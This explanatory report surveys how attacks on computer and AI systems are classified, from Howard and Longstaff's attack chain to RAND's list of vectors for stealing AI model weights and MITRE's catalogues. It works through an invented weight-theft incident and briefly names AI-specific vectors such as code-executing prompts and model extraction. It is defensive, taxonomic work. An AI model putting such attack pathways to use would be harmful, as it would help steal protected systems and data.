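# How attacks on computing and AI systems are classified by method

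## What is an attack pathway, and what exactly is being classified?

An attack pathway is the sequence of steps an attacker takes to get from outside a computer system to a goal, such as a copy of secret files. Each step uses a method, such as a deceptive phone call, a stolen password, or a program that exploits a software fault. A method that can serve as a step is called an attack vector, and the step that first gets the attacker into the target system is called initial access.

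Researchers have classified attacks since at least the late 1980s, mostly so that people who deal with different attacks can compare what they have seen. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) complained that much of the available security information could not be combined or compared because each organisation used its own terms. Usage still varies. The Financial Stability Board's *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), a vocabulary for banks and their regulators, defines a "threat vector" as a "path or route" to the target, which could mean one step or the whole pathway. The difference matters because most serious pathways contain several vectors.

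### The basic terms

A weakness is a general type of mistake in design or code, and a vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific system that an attacker can use. For example, failing to check who is requesting a file is a weakness. If a particular version of a payroll program makes this mistake and gives the salary list to any visitor, that version has a vulnerability. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines the two terms in much the same way. MITRE is an American non-profit organisation, and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is its public list of more than 900 weaknesses. In a separate register, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), each publicly known vulnerability has its own number.

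An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. In this example, it is a short script that sends the payroll program the one request it mishandles. A patch is a change to installed software that fixes a vulnerability. Until the company installs the patch, the payroll program has an unpatched vulnerability. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know of it or have not mitigated it.

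A credential is a password, key, token or certificate that proves who a user or program is. Authentication is the check that a user is who they claim to be, and authorisation is the set of rules on what that user may then do. A mail system authenticates a clerk when it accepts the clerk's password, and applies authorisation rules when it refuses to show the clerk the director's mailbox. Official glossaries define "credential" differently. The *Rarangi kupu Glossary* from NCSC, New Zealand's cyber security agency, counts a password as a credential. In the digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, a password is an "authenticator", and the credential is the record that ties it to a person. NIST warns that many of these terms lack a single, consistent definition.

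A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that someone put there on purpose, such as a secret password that a programmer builds into a product and that opens every customer's copy. Intent separates it from an ordinary flaw; the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* quotes a US commission's phrase, "an intentionally designed vulnerability". But NIST's *backdoor* entry also gives a second sense, a malicious program that listens for commands over a network. An intruder may install such a program after getting in by a different route. So "the attackers used a backdoor" can describe either how they got in or how they kept access afterwards, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will look for the wrong flaw.

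A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system open to attack even though its software works correctly. For example, a website may be set to let every visitor read a folder of medical records.

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. They matter to attackers because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The copier also needs the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights. With both, the copier can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring,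 while the owner still has the original.

### An invented incident

Suppose a company trains AI models and closely guards the weights of its best one. An attacker calls the company's help desk, pretends to be an employee who cannot log in, and persuades the staff to reset that employee's password. The attacker logs in with the new password, finds a server on the company's network with an unpatched vulnerability, and exploits it to gain administrator rights. The attacker then finds a second copy of the model weights, which an engineer had left in storage that all staff can read, and copies it.

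The story is made up, but its steps are ordinary. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* attributes 6% of breaches to pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with a false story, often by telephone. Slow patching is even more common. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. As for the open storage, Verizon found that outside suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and permission misconfigurations in their cloud accounts.

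This attack could be classified in three ways. It could be social engineering, the deception of people, because it began with a phone call. It could be exploitation of an unpatched vulnerability, because that is where software failed and an ordinary user became an administrator. There is also a good case for misconfiguration, because all staff could read that storage, so the employee's login was enough to copy the weights. The administrator rights may have helped the caller look around, but patching the server would have left the second copy just as exposed.

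All three answers are defensible, because each describes a different step of the same pathway. The choice also affects the statistics. Exploitation of vulnerabilities is the most common initial access vector in Verizon's data, at 31% of breaches. The invented incident would not count toward that 31%, because the caller used the exploit only after gaining initial access.

The company's lawyers might well give a fourth answer, "data theft", which describes the outcome of the attack rather than a step in it.

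### Flaws, methods, results, attackers and incidents

Howard and Longstaff describe an attack as a chain in which an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action on a target, obtains an unauthorised result and so reaches an objective. A classification can sort any of these parts, or the whole chain. Most of the sample classes below come from Howard and Longstaff.

| What the scheme sorts | Sample classes | The invented incident |
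|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Mistakes in design, in code or in configuration | The server's flaw and the open storage; perhaps the reset procedure |
| Methods | Deceiving people, logging in with another person's password, using an exploit | All three |
| Results | Increased access, disclosure of information, denial of service | Increased access, then disclosure |
| Attackers | Spies, professional criminals, vandals | Unknown |
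| Whole incidents | A group of attacks that share attackers, aims or timing | One incident made of several attacks |

The first row says "perhaps" because definitions of a vulnerability differ. NIST's *vulnerability* entry collects more than a dozen from official documents. A help desk that resets passwords on a caller's word has a vulnerability under the many definitions that include an organisation's security procedures and internal controls, but not under the one that covers only an "error, flaw, or mistake in computer software". Whether the open storage counts is also unclear. The *Vulnerability* page of CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre for security incidents, accepts configuration decisions as a cause of vulnerabilities but concedes that the term is difficult to define precisely. Depending on the definition, the caller encountered one, two or three vulnerabilities.

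In practice, much of the confusion comes from schemes or people that mix up the rows of the table, most visibly flaws and results. Suppose a program reads past the end of the memory it should read and so reveals somebody's password. The flaw is the faulty read, but many analysts record such a case as "information exposure", which is the result. MITRE discourages using *CWE-200*, its entry for exposure of sensitive information, for real vulnerabilities, partly because dozens of different weaknesses can end in a loss of confidentiality.

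The conditions for an attack can also be mistaken for its root cause. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* analyzes a typical description, in which a flaw lets an "unauthenticated attacker" read sensitive data with full administrator rights. "Unauthenticated attacker" states who can carry out the attack and doesn't establish that the product lacks a login check. "Gain privileges" doesn't identify the root cause either, because it names a result.

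Howard and Longstaff observed that authors who set out to list methods of attack often end up listing tools, such as viruses or password-cracking programs. Other lists mix methods with flaws and results. A well-regarded list from a 1994 textbook on firewalls, which Howard and Longstaff reproduce, has seven categories, including stealing passwords (a method), bugs and backdoors (flaws) and denial of service (a result). In that list, the invented incident's phone call would go under social engineering and its server under bugs and backdoors, but the open storage has no obvious place.

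Classifying attacks by attacker can separate attacks that are otherwise identical. A foreign spy and a rival firm's employee could take exactly the same steps, but Howard and Longstaff would put them in different classes because their objectives differ. The targeted company may never learn which of the two attacked it.

The word "incident" has no fixed meaning either, which complicates counting whole incidents. Howard and Longstaff define an incident as a group of related attacks, so it needs an attacker. The Financial Stability Board heard mixed views on whether the definition should require malice and decided that it should not. An administrator who accidentally wipes a database therefore causes an incident in the Board's sense, even without an attack. Conversely, if the help desk had refused the caller, there would have been an attack but no incident. Verizon also distinguishes an incident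 from a breach, which requires confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. If the company's records showed only that the caller could have read the weights, Verizon would not count the case as a breach.

### Who uses the classifications

Incident responders, who investigate and contain an attack, need to know its steps in order, so a single label for the whole attack is of little use to them. In the invented case, they would have to cancel the new password and then find out what else the caller did with administrator rights. Howard and Longstaff's chain suits this work because a defence can break it at any link. Patches remove vulnerabilities, stronger access controls block actions, and encryption can stop an attacker from reading a copied file. Many responders now describe the steps with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour.

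Statisticians instead want a few broad classes that they can apply to thousands of cases. Verizon's 2026 study covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, with records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Verizon translates these records into one vocabulary, VERIS, which has seven categories of action, such as hacking, social attacks and error. Verizon admits that it often lacks the specific details of a case, so a finer scheme would leave many fields blank.

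For people who build defences, the flaw matters most, especially the type of mistake behind it. A software company told only that an attacker "gained privileges" through its product does not know what to repair. Once it learns that the product omits a login check, it can add the check and look for the same omission elsewhere. MITRE recommends tracing vulnerabilities to their root causes so that developers can remove whole classes of them, though it says the industry does not yet do this accurately at scale.

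Risk assessors work before an attack has happened. RAND compiled a list of attack vectors that could lead to the theft of model weights, and asked experts how feasible each would be for five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. RAND drew on ATT&CK but did not adopt its structure, because it wanted to focus on weight theft and keep the terms plain for readers outside the security industry. It has since adapted the approach to research know-how, which can leak in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. It describes the protection a company would probably need if it chose to guard a given insight, and leaves that choice to others.

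## How is a taxonomy of attacks built, and what makes one good?

A taxonomy divides a field into classes and sets out how those classes relate. Its builders must decide what to record about each case and which differences to ignore. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) concluded in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* that no taxonomy is neutral. Each rests on a theory of the things it sorts, so its builders should arrange it around the questions they want to answer. If police and programmers study the same thousand break-ins, the police will want them sorted by culprit and the programmers by flaw, and neither group will get much use from the other's arrangement.

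Howard and Longstaff started mostly from theory. They worked out what an attack consists of, then refined their classes by applying them to incidents reported to CERT/CC. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) started from the practical problem of how an AI company can stop people from stealing its weights. The two schemes look quite different, and some faults in one would be harmless in the other.

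### Six criteria

Howard and Longstaff, drawing on a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso, held that a satisfactory taxonomy has classes that are:

- mutually exclusive: the classes do not overlap, so a case that belongs to one belongs to no other;
- exhaustive: together, the classes cover every possibility;
- unambiguous: the definitions are precise enough to leave no doubt about where a case goes, whoever is classifying;
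- repeatable: classifying the same case again gives the same answer, whoever does it;
- accepted: the classes are logical and intuitive enough that people could come to approve of them generally;
- useful: people can learn something about the field from them.

A critic can test whether the classes are mutually exclusive and exhaustive by looking for a case that fits two classes or none. Testing repeatability requires an experiment in which several people classify the same set of cases. Repeatability is similar to unambiguity but not identical, since two analysts can agree on what every class means and still classify a case differently because the evidence is thin.

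Usefulness has to be one of the criteria because the others are easy to satisfy without it. A scheme that sorted attacks by the day of the week on which they began would be exclusive, exhaustive and, given good logs, repeatable, but it would be nearly worthless. Similarly, adding a class called "other" makes any list exhaustive, but the more cases end up there, the less anyone learns.

Howard and Longstaff did not expect any taxonomy to meet all six criteria. They wrote that a taxonomy approximates reality and will fall short somewhere, particularly when the data are imprecise and uncertain, as security data usually are.

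Later writers have altered the list. *AVOIDIT*, a taxonomy of cyber attacks by Simmons, Ellis and colleagues, has eight requirements, adding that newcomers should be able to understand the scheme and that its terms should follow established usage. It also redefines "accepted" to mean that a taxonomy builds on earlier work that is already well accepted. This rules out a wholly new scheme, which could have passed on its merits under Howard and Longstaff's wording.

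### Objections to the earlier schemes

The simplest taxonomy is a list of defined terms. Howard and Longstaff give the example of a list of 24 terms from a 1995 handbook on computer crime, including wiretapping, password sniffing, viruses and logic bombs. The terms overlap, because a virus (a program that copies itself into other programs) may carry a logic bomb (code that lies dormant until some condition triggers it). People also disagree on definitions, even for a word as common as "virus". The lists also keep growing. The researcher Fred Cohen published one with 39 terms in 1995 and another with 96 two years later, and he thought a complete list was impossible.

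The most serious fault is that a single attack can belong under several terms, because real attackers combine methods. This would be true even if better definitions kept the terms from overlapping. Any scheme that gives a whole attack one label has the same problem, which influenced the alternative that Howard and Longstaff built.

Grouping the terms into a few broad categories helps a little. Cheswick and Bellovin (1994), in the firewall textbook whose mixture of methods, flaws and results came up earlier, have seven:

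1. stealing passwords;
2. social engineering;
3. bugs and backdoors;
4. authentication failures;
5. protocol failures, meaning faults in the rules by which computers communicate;
6. information leakage, meaning the misuse of services that give out information administrators need;
7. denial of service.

Howard and Longstaff call this one of the more thoughtful lists, but say that it has most of the same problems as a long list of terms. In the invented help-desk call, for example, the caller talked the staff into something they should not have done, which is social engineering, and got a working password for another person's account, which is stealing passwords. The call fits two of the seven categories even though it did not combine methods.

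Other authors classify attacks by result. Cohen used three classes: corruption, when someone alters information without permission; leakage, when information ends up where it should not be; and denial, when a service becomes unavailable. These classes come much closer to being mutually exclusive, and Howard and Longstaff found only two kinds of attack that did not fit, those in which the intruder only wants more access or uses a computer's resources without disturbing anyone. They objected, however, that three classes reveal very little. Copied model weights and a clerk's misaddressed email would both be leakage, though a company would prevent them in completely different ways.

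Neumann and Parker (1989) worked from cases. They sorted misuse reported to a long-running forum on computer risks into eight classes, for which Amoroso later supplied examples:

| Class | Amoroso's example |
|---|---|
| External information theft | Glancing at someone's screen |
| External abuse of resources | Smashing a disk drive |
| Masquerading | Recording a network transmission and playing it back |
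| Pest programs | Installing a malicious program |
| Bypassing authentication or authority | Cracking a password |
| Authority abuse | Falsifying records |
| Abuse through inaction | Deliberately bad administration |
| Indirect abuse | Using another system to create a malicious program |

Howard and Longstaff concede that a carefully built list of this kind could meet the first four criteria. They object that the classes are not intuitive and have no structure connecting them, which would make wide acceptance difficult. This is their weakest objection, because it is a prediction about other people's preferences and there was already some evidence against it. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, had surveyed the field, chosen Neumann and Parker's scheme as the basis for their own classes of technique, and refined it with data from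 a realistic intrusion experiment. They also added a separate classification by result, and introduced the term "dimension" for aspects such as technique and result.

Landwehr and colleagues had already used three dimensions. They documented 50 real security flaws and classified each one by how it entered the system (its genesis), when it entered, and where in the system it sits. Genesis separates inadvertent flaws from intentional ones, and the intentional ones are either malicious, such as a backdoor planted to do harm, or nonmalicious, such as a feature for remote repairs that also lets intruders in. Of the 50 flaws, 38 arose during development, three during maintenance and nine during operation, although Landwehr and colleagues warn that their sample is not representative. A flaw's location may be the operating system, supporting programs, an application or the hardware.

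Landwehr and colleagues chose the dimensions to fit the decisions they wanted to inform. If most flaws are accidents, spending money on code review and testing makes sense, but if people plant the worst ones on purpose, a company may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers.

Howard and Longstaff object that terms in Landwehr and colleagues' taxonomy, such as "Trojan horse", have no agreed definition, that its "other" classes suggest it is not exhaustive, and that a real attack could go in several places. They conclude that it is mainly a sophisticated list and of limited use for classifying attacks. Its limited use for attacks is hardly a fault, since Landwehr and colleagues set out to classify flaws. Howard and Longstaff partly admit this when they guess that Landwehr and colleagues would want to classify only the individual parts of an attack.

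Landwehr and colleagues tried to make their classes exclusive and exhaustive where they could, but acknowledged that this is often infeasible at the finer levels. Sometimes the difficulty comes from differences between systems rather than from how the classes are worded. In their example, letting users install programs seems to be a flaw in an air traffic control system, but forbidding it on a home computer would be absurdly restrictive.

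### A chain instead of a list

Howard and Longstaff's remedy was to classify each link of the chain described earlier, from attacker to objective, separately instead of giving an attack one label. An action and its target make an event, such as a login or the reading of a file, which may be innocent. The five links from tool to result make an attack. An incident consists of one or more attacks, along with the attackers and their objectives.

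Each link has its own short list of classes:

| Link | Classes |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Hacker, spy, terrorist, corporate raider, professional criminal, vandal, voyeur |
| Tool | Physical attack, information exchange, user command, script or program, autonomous agent, toolkit, distributed tool, data tap |
| Vulnerability | Design, implementation, configuration |
| Action | Probe, scan, flood, authenticate, bypass, spoof, read, copy, steal, modify, delete |
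| Target | Account, process, data, component, computer, network, internetwork |
| Unauthorised result | Increased access, disclosure of information, corruption of information, denial of service, theft of resources |
| Objective | Challenge, status or thrill; political gain; financial gain; damage |

The advantage over a list is largely that an analyst can describe many kinds of attack by combining a small number of terms. The five links of an attack have 34 terms in total, which give 8 × 3 × 11 × 7 × 5 = 9,240 combinations, although many of these make no sense.

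Some of the tool classes still overlap. For example, a toolkit contains scripts, and someone has to type a command to start it. Howard and Longstaff therefore have the analyst record only the most sophisticated tool used. They claim only that this makes the classes exclusive "in practice".

The invented incident becomes three attacks:

| Link | The call and the login | The server | The open storage |
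|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Information exchange | Script or program | User command |
| Vulnerability | Design, if the reset procedure counts | Implementation | Configuration |
| Action | Authenticate | Bypass | Copy |
| Target | Account | Account (the administrator's) | Data |
| Unauthorised result | Increased access | Increased access | Disclosure of information |

Howard and Longstaff use "information exchange" for getting information out of people, which includes social engineering. The login counts as "authenticate" because the caller presented a valid name and password, even though they belonged to someone else. "Bypass" applies only when an attacker goes around the login check, as this one did on the server. The attacker "copied" the weights rather than "stole" them, because stealing in this vocabulary leaves the owner without the thing taken.

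The three competing descriptions of the incident, as social engineering, exploitation and misconfiguration, are now in separate columns. This is an improvement because nobody has to choose between them.

Classifying an attack still takes judgement, and two analysts could follow the same definitions and reach different results. Howard and Longstaff give changing an account's password as an example of "modify", so a second analyst could reasonably record the reset and the login as separate events. The server's vulnerability is "implementation" only if a programmer made a mistake in carrying out a sound design, and that is not clear from the story.

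The chain also leaves out information a defender would want. The classes do not show how one attack depended on another. The login made the copying possible, while the administrator rights may have contributed nothing, yet all three columns look equally important. The scheme does not distinguish an unpatched vulnerability from a zero-day either. Both would be classed as "design" or "implementation", though an update could have closed only the unpatched one.

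Daigle (2001), in *An Analysis of the Computer and Network Attack Taxonomy*, a thesis for the US Air Force, asked people who work in security what they made of the scheme. He began with the earlier version from Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, which Howard had used to classify 4,299 incidents. That version had five links, with a single link called "access" where the later one has vulnerability, action and target. Only Howard's dissertation committee had reviewed it. Daigle sent out 18 questionnaires and got ten back:

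| Criterion | Agreed that the 1997 version met it | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 6 | 4 |
| Exhaustive | 6 | 4 |
| Unambiguous | 6 | 4 |
| Repeatable | 6 | 3 |
| Accepted | 8 | 1 |
| Useful | 10 | 0 |

Ten people are too few to settle anything, and they gave opinions about the scheme rather than testing whether several people would classify the same attack alike. Still, all of them found the scheme useful, including those who thought it failed on exclusiveness or clarity. Their complaints about overlap centred on the attacker classes, because one hacker can be both a terrorist working for an enemy nation and a vandal who does frivolous damage. Some noticed that the tools did not include social engineering, which the 1998 version covers with "information exchange". Daigle concluded that both versions were satisfactory and that his respondents seemed to prefer the later one.

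He also compared the scheme with the forms that six response organisations, most of them military, used to collect reports. The forms asked for only some of the information the taxonomy needs. Even with good classes, an analyst cannot fill in a link if the form did not ask the victim about it.

### Hansman and Hunt's four dimensions

A later scheme with fewer parts began as an honours project at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, *A Taxonomy of Network and Computer Attack Methodologies* (Hansman, 2003). Hunt and Hansman (2005) developed it for response teams that have to categorise attacks every day. It has four dimensions: the attack vector, which here also covers the attack's main behaviour; the target; the vulnerability; and the payload, meaning the effects. It leaves out the attackers and their objectives, which suits a team that has to handle an attack long before anyone knows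 who was behind it.

Simmons and colleagues describe a vulnerability dimension in which an analyst enters the vulnerability's catalogue number or, if there is none, one of Howard's classes. In the invented incident, the analyst would enter a number for the server but "configuration" for the open storage, because a company's own careless setting is not a flaw in a published product and so has no number. Applegate and Stavrou note that users can add further dimensions as they need them.

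In a taxonomy with several dimensions, an attack needs one value on each dimension instead of one label overall, which relaxes the requirement that categories be mutually exclusive. But a blended attack, which uses several vulnerabilities at once, needs several values on the same dimension, so it still does not fit exclusive categories. Hansman and Hunt said that blended attacks needed more work. Simmons and colleagues offer a tree in which an analyst can attach several vulnerabilities to one attack, and they add a dimension for defences, such as patching a system or taking it off the network. Their list of attack vectors, however, mixes methods with flaws, as the 1994 textbook did, by putting social engineering next to misconfiguration and several kinds of coding error.

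### How RAND compiled its list

RAND meant its list to help companies and governments discuss what protection model weights need. Its researchers read academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and news coverage, and they interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for national security bodies, and six were prominent figures in the security industry. The others were four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations and two specialists in insider threats.

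RAND gathered possible methods from the literature and from experts, and listed a method if it found a case of someone using it successfully against a real digital system. The evidence for attacks on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, is typical. The security company ESET had identified 17 families of malicious software that reached such networks through USB devices over 15 years.

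RAND also included some methods without a public case. It included several AI-specific methods because most of the experts who commented thought them undeveloped but likely, and a few advanced methods because more than one expert testified that states had used them, although the evidence was not public. Readers cannot check that testimony, which is a weakness, but requiring public evidence would probably have been worse. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list drawn only from published cases would leave out many of the methods that the most dangerous attackers use.

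RAND drew on both ATT&CK and ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart for AI systems, but it adopted neither structure because it wanted to focus on theft and spare outsiders extra terminology. It left out the poisoning of training data, a well-known attack on AI systems, because this is unlikely to be a step towards stealing weights. It also left out many of an attacker's supporting activities and kept the steps that bring the attacker directly closer to the weights. But it included methods that would hardly appear in a catalogue of computer attacks, such as bribery and military force.

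The result is 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

| Category | Number | Attack vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Vulnerabilities for which a patch exists; reported vulnerabilities without a full patch; individual zero-days; access to zero-days at scale |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering; guessing or cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; expanding illegitimate access, for example by gaining higher privileges |
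| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Flaws in encryption or authentication; intentional backdoors; code vulnerabilities in the access control system; obtaining a secret on which a protocol depends |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | 3 | Wrong configuration, or a security policy that nobody carried out; extra, less secure copies; alternative, less secure ways to log in |
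| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | Existing vulnerabilities in machine learning software and hardware; deliberate compromise of the machine learning supply chain; prompts that cause code to run; model extraction (working out weights from a model's answers); model distillation (training an imitation on those answers) |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Digital access to air-gapped networks; side-channel attacks (inferring secrets from power use, sound or other leaks); eavesdropping and wiretaps |
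| Unauthorised physical access to systems | 7 | Direct access to sensitive systems; planted portable devices; devices in other locations; evading physical access controls; defeating hardware protection; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Services and equipment the organisation uses; code and infrastructure built into its own software; vendors with access to information |
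| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a candidate in a job; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation itself approves |

After describing the main catalogues in use, this report follows the order of the first four categories. It covers software flaws, then stolen credentials and defeated login checks, then backdoors and suppliers together, and then misconfigurations.

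### Does it matter that RAND's classes overlap?

RAND's list would fail Howard and Longstaff's requirement that categories not overlap, because each of the three steps in the invented incident fits more than one vector. The call to the help desk is social engineering, but it also fits RAND's category for alternative ways to log in, which includes procedures for people who have forgotten their passwords. The exploit on the server could fit three categories. It used a vulnerability for which a patch exists, it expanded illegitimate access, and, because it raised an ordinary user's privileges, it could count as a code vulnerability in the access control system. The open storage fits two categories because it was wrongly configured and held an extra, less secure copy.

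An attack with two separate steps deserves an entry for each. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, under two vectors. The attacker exploited an old flaw on an employee's home computer, then recorded the employee's password and used it. The server case is different because a single step has three possible entries.

RAND acknowledges that its categories overlap and says they exist "primarily for readability". It notes that running unauthorised code overlaps considerably with other categories, as do backdoors and supply chain attacks, and it describes physical access as a possible subcategory of nontrivial access.

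RAND also acknowledges that the list is not exhaustive, since it assumes that attackers, especially states, have methods that security experts do not yet know of. The list may not be unambiguous or repeatable, because two careful analysts could put the server step in different categories. It does better on acceptance, at least by Howard and Longstaff's wording, because RAND chose plain terms that a policymaker can follow, though not all of the experts it consulted supported everything in the report.

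The overlaps do little harm to the list's usefulness. A security team can use it to check whether its own company is protected against each vector, and if two entries lead the team to the same server, it loses only a few minutes. An omission does much more harm, because attacks in different RAND categories are often independent routes to the weights, and excellent protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Exhaustiveness therefore matters far more than exclusiveness in a checklist, and RAND was probably right to list extra copies of the weights separately even though many of them are also configuration mistakes.

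Overlap between categories could still cause problems for a company that gave each category to a different team. The credentials team might assume that the forgotten-password procedure belonged to the alternative-login team, which might assume the reverse. With neither team securing the procedure, the help desk would keep resetting passwords for anyone with a convincing story.

Overlap causes more problems when people use a taxonomy for counting. The number 38 depends partly on how finely RAND divided the attacks. Software vulnerabilities have four entries in the first category alone, divided by how widely known they are and how many the attacker has. Social engineering has one entry, although RAND describes mass campaigns and carefully targeted ones separately beneath it. The number of entries for a type of attack therefore doesn't measure its importance. Anyone who used the list to compile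 statistics on real attacks would also need a rule for steps like the one on the server, or they could count the same break-in in three categories. RAND did not compile such statistics. Its experts only scored feasibility, and an expert can score two overlapping vectors without deciding where one ends and the other begins.

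## Which classifications are in use, and how do they fit together?

RAND wrote its list for a single project. Most people who record attacks instead use a standing catalogue that someone else maintains, because this lets other people compare records with theirs. Six catalogues are in wide use, and they differ mostly in what an entry describes.

| Catalogue | One entry describes | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
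| CVE | A vulnerability in a specific product | A flat list, numbered by year |
| CWE | A type of mistake | A tree, from broad types to narrow ones |
| CAPEC | A way to take advantage of a type of mistake | A tree with three levels of detail |
| Cyber kill chain | A stage of an intrusion | Seven stages in order |
| ATT&CK | Something attackers do | Attackers' goals, with methods under each |
| VERIS | A whole incident | Four headings: actor, action, asset, attribute |

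MITRE created CVE, CWE, CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) and ATT&CK. Lockheed Martin published the kill chain in 2011, and Verizon developed VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing). Nobody designed the six as a set, so they overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

### One flaw in several catalogues

In late May 2023 the extortion group Cl0p began stealing files from organisations that used MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending large files. Progress Software, which makes the program, announced the flaw (CVE-2023-34362) on 31 May.

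A CVE record is short. This one names the product and the affected versions, links to the maker's notice, and describes how an attacker could reach the program's database through SQL injection without logging in. The CVE number gives vendors, journalists and scanning tools a common way to refer to the flaw. It doesn't rank the flaw, so people who need a ranking use other schemes, such as CVSS for severity, EPSS for the chance of exploitation, and the US government's KEV list of flaws that attackers have already used.

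Programs use SQL to give instructions to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database instructions where a program expects plain data, such as a name in a form. A program without proper safeguards passes them to the database, which runs them. CWE-89 is the entry for this weakness in any product. It falls under CWE-74 in the tree, which covers injection in general, including injection of operating system commands. A developer who learns that MOVEit had a CWE-89 flaw knows what to look for in an unrelated product.

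CAPEC-66 describes SQL injection from the attacker's side. It covers the attack's prerequisites, usual stages, likely consequences and defences, and lists CWE-89 among the related weaknesses. Narrower patterns under it include blind SQL injection, in which the attacker never sees the database's output and has to infer it from how the application behaves.

ATT&CK has no technique called SQL injection. In their design paper *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018, revised 2020), Strom, Applebaum and colleagues use it as an example of something that does not deserve its own entry. SQL injection has many variants, but defenders detect and prevent them in much the same way, and attackers use them all to get into a system through a flaw in its software. The paper therefore puts SQL injection inside a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, and refers readers to CWE and CAPEC for the details. The MOVEit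 attacks belong under Exploit Public-Facing Application.

The step from weakness to technique depends on circumstances, unlike the step from CVE to CWE. The MOVEit flaw is SQL injection wherever the server is. But if an intruder already inside a company used it against a server that only staff could reach, the better match would be Exploitation of Remote Services, a technique for moving between machines. Strom and colleagues knew of few reported cases of attackers using SQL injection that way. Even so, anyone building a table that converts CVE numbers straight into techniques has to assume something about where the server was and what the attacker wanted.

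After exploiting the flaw, Cl0p installed a small program that took commands through the web server, which is a separate ATT&CK technique, and then copied the files. In VERIS, each victim would have its own record. Well over 2,000 organisations lost data, so one CVE entry and one weakness correspond to thousands of incidents. Counts of flaws and counts of incidents are therefore likely to be only weakly related.

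### The cyber kill chain

Lockheed Martin divided an intrusion into seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, or studying the target;
2. weaponisation, or preparing a malicious file;
3. delivery, often by email;
4. exploitation, when the file makes use of a flaw;
5. installation of a program that keeps the attacker's access open;
6. command and control, when that program starts taking orders from outside;
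7. actions on objectives, such as copying data.

In this model, the attacker has to complete every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the intrusion. The model works well for malicious email attachments, which it was evidently designed to describe. It works less well for the invented help-desk incident, where the attacker prepared no malicious file and installed nothing. The phone call might count as delivery, but nearly everything after the login (the search for a server, the exploit, the copying of the weights) falls into the last stage.

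More generally, Strom and colleagues think models at this level are useful for describing the overall process, but cannot show what individual actions an attacker takes, how one action leads to another, or which defences apply to each. At the other extreme, exploit databases are detailed but give little idea of when an attacker would use a given exploit. Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between the two.

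### How ATT&CK works

ATT&CK began as an aid to experiments inside MITRE. From 2010, MITRE's researchers used a heavily monitored part of the company's network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a shared list of what real attackers do. The researchers wanted to get better at detecting intruders, so they assumed the attacker was already inside. The first version, from 2013, therefore dealt mainly with what attackers do on Windows machines after breaking in. MITRE later extended ATT&CK to other systems and to the steps before and during entry.

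It describes behaviour at four levels:

- A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given step. One is Credential Access, which means getting hold of passwords and the like.
- A technique is a way to achieve the goal. OS Credential Dumping, for example, means extracting stored credentials from an operating system.
- A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, such as taking the credentials from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins.
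- A procedure is what a particular attacker did in a particular case, including the tools. One procedure can involve several techniques at once.

MITRE added sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad while others covered one narrow trick. Each sub-technique has only one parent technique, which keeps the structure manageable, but a technique can serve several tactics. Valid Accounts, the use of a real account's login, appears under four tactics: getting in, staying in, gaining higher privileges and avoiding notice.

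Because tactics are goals, the same action can belong to different techniques. In an example from Strom and colleagues, an attacker who deletes files to cover their tracks is removing evidence, while one who deletes them to hurt the victim is destroying data. These are separate techniques, listed under separate tactics. The computer's logs may look identical in both cases, so the analyst has to work out what the attacker was trying to do.

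#### What gets in

MITRE draws on threat reports, conference talks, samples of malicious software, and contributions from people who investigate or imitate attacks. Strom and colleagues sort the evidence for a technique into four grades:

| Grade | Evidence that attackers use the technique |
|---|---|
| Reported | Public reports of real use |
| Reported, non-public | Private reports of real use, though public sources show that the technique exists |
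| Underreported | Use is likely, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to share |
| Unreported | None, but researchers who test defences have published the method |

MITRE's staff use their discretion for the two lower grades, considering how credible the source is or how useful the method would be to an attacker.

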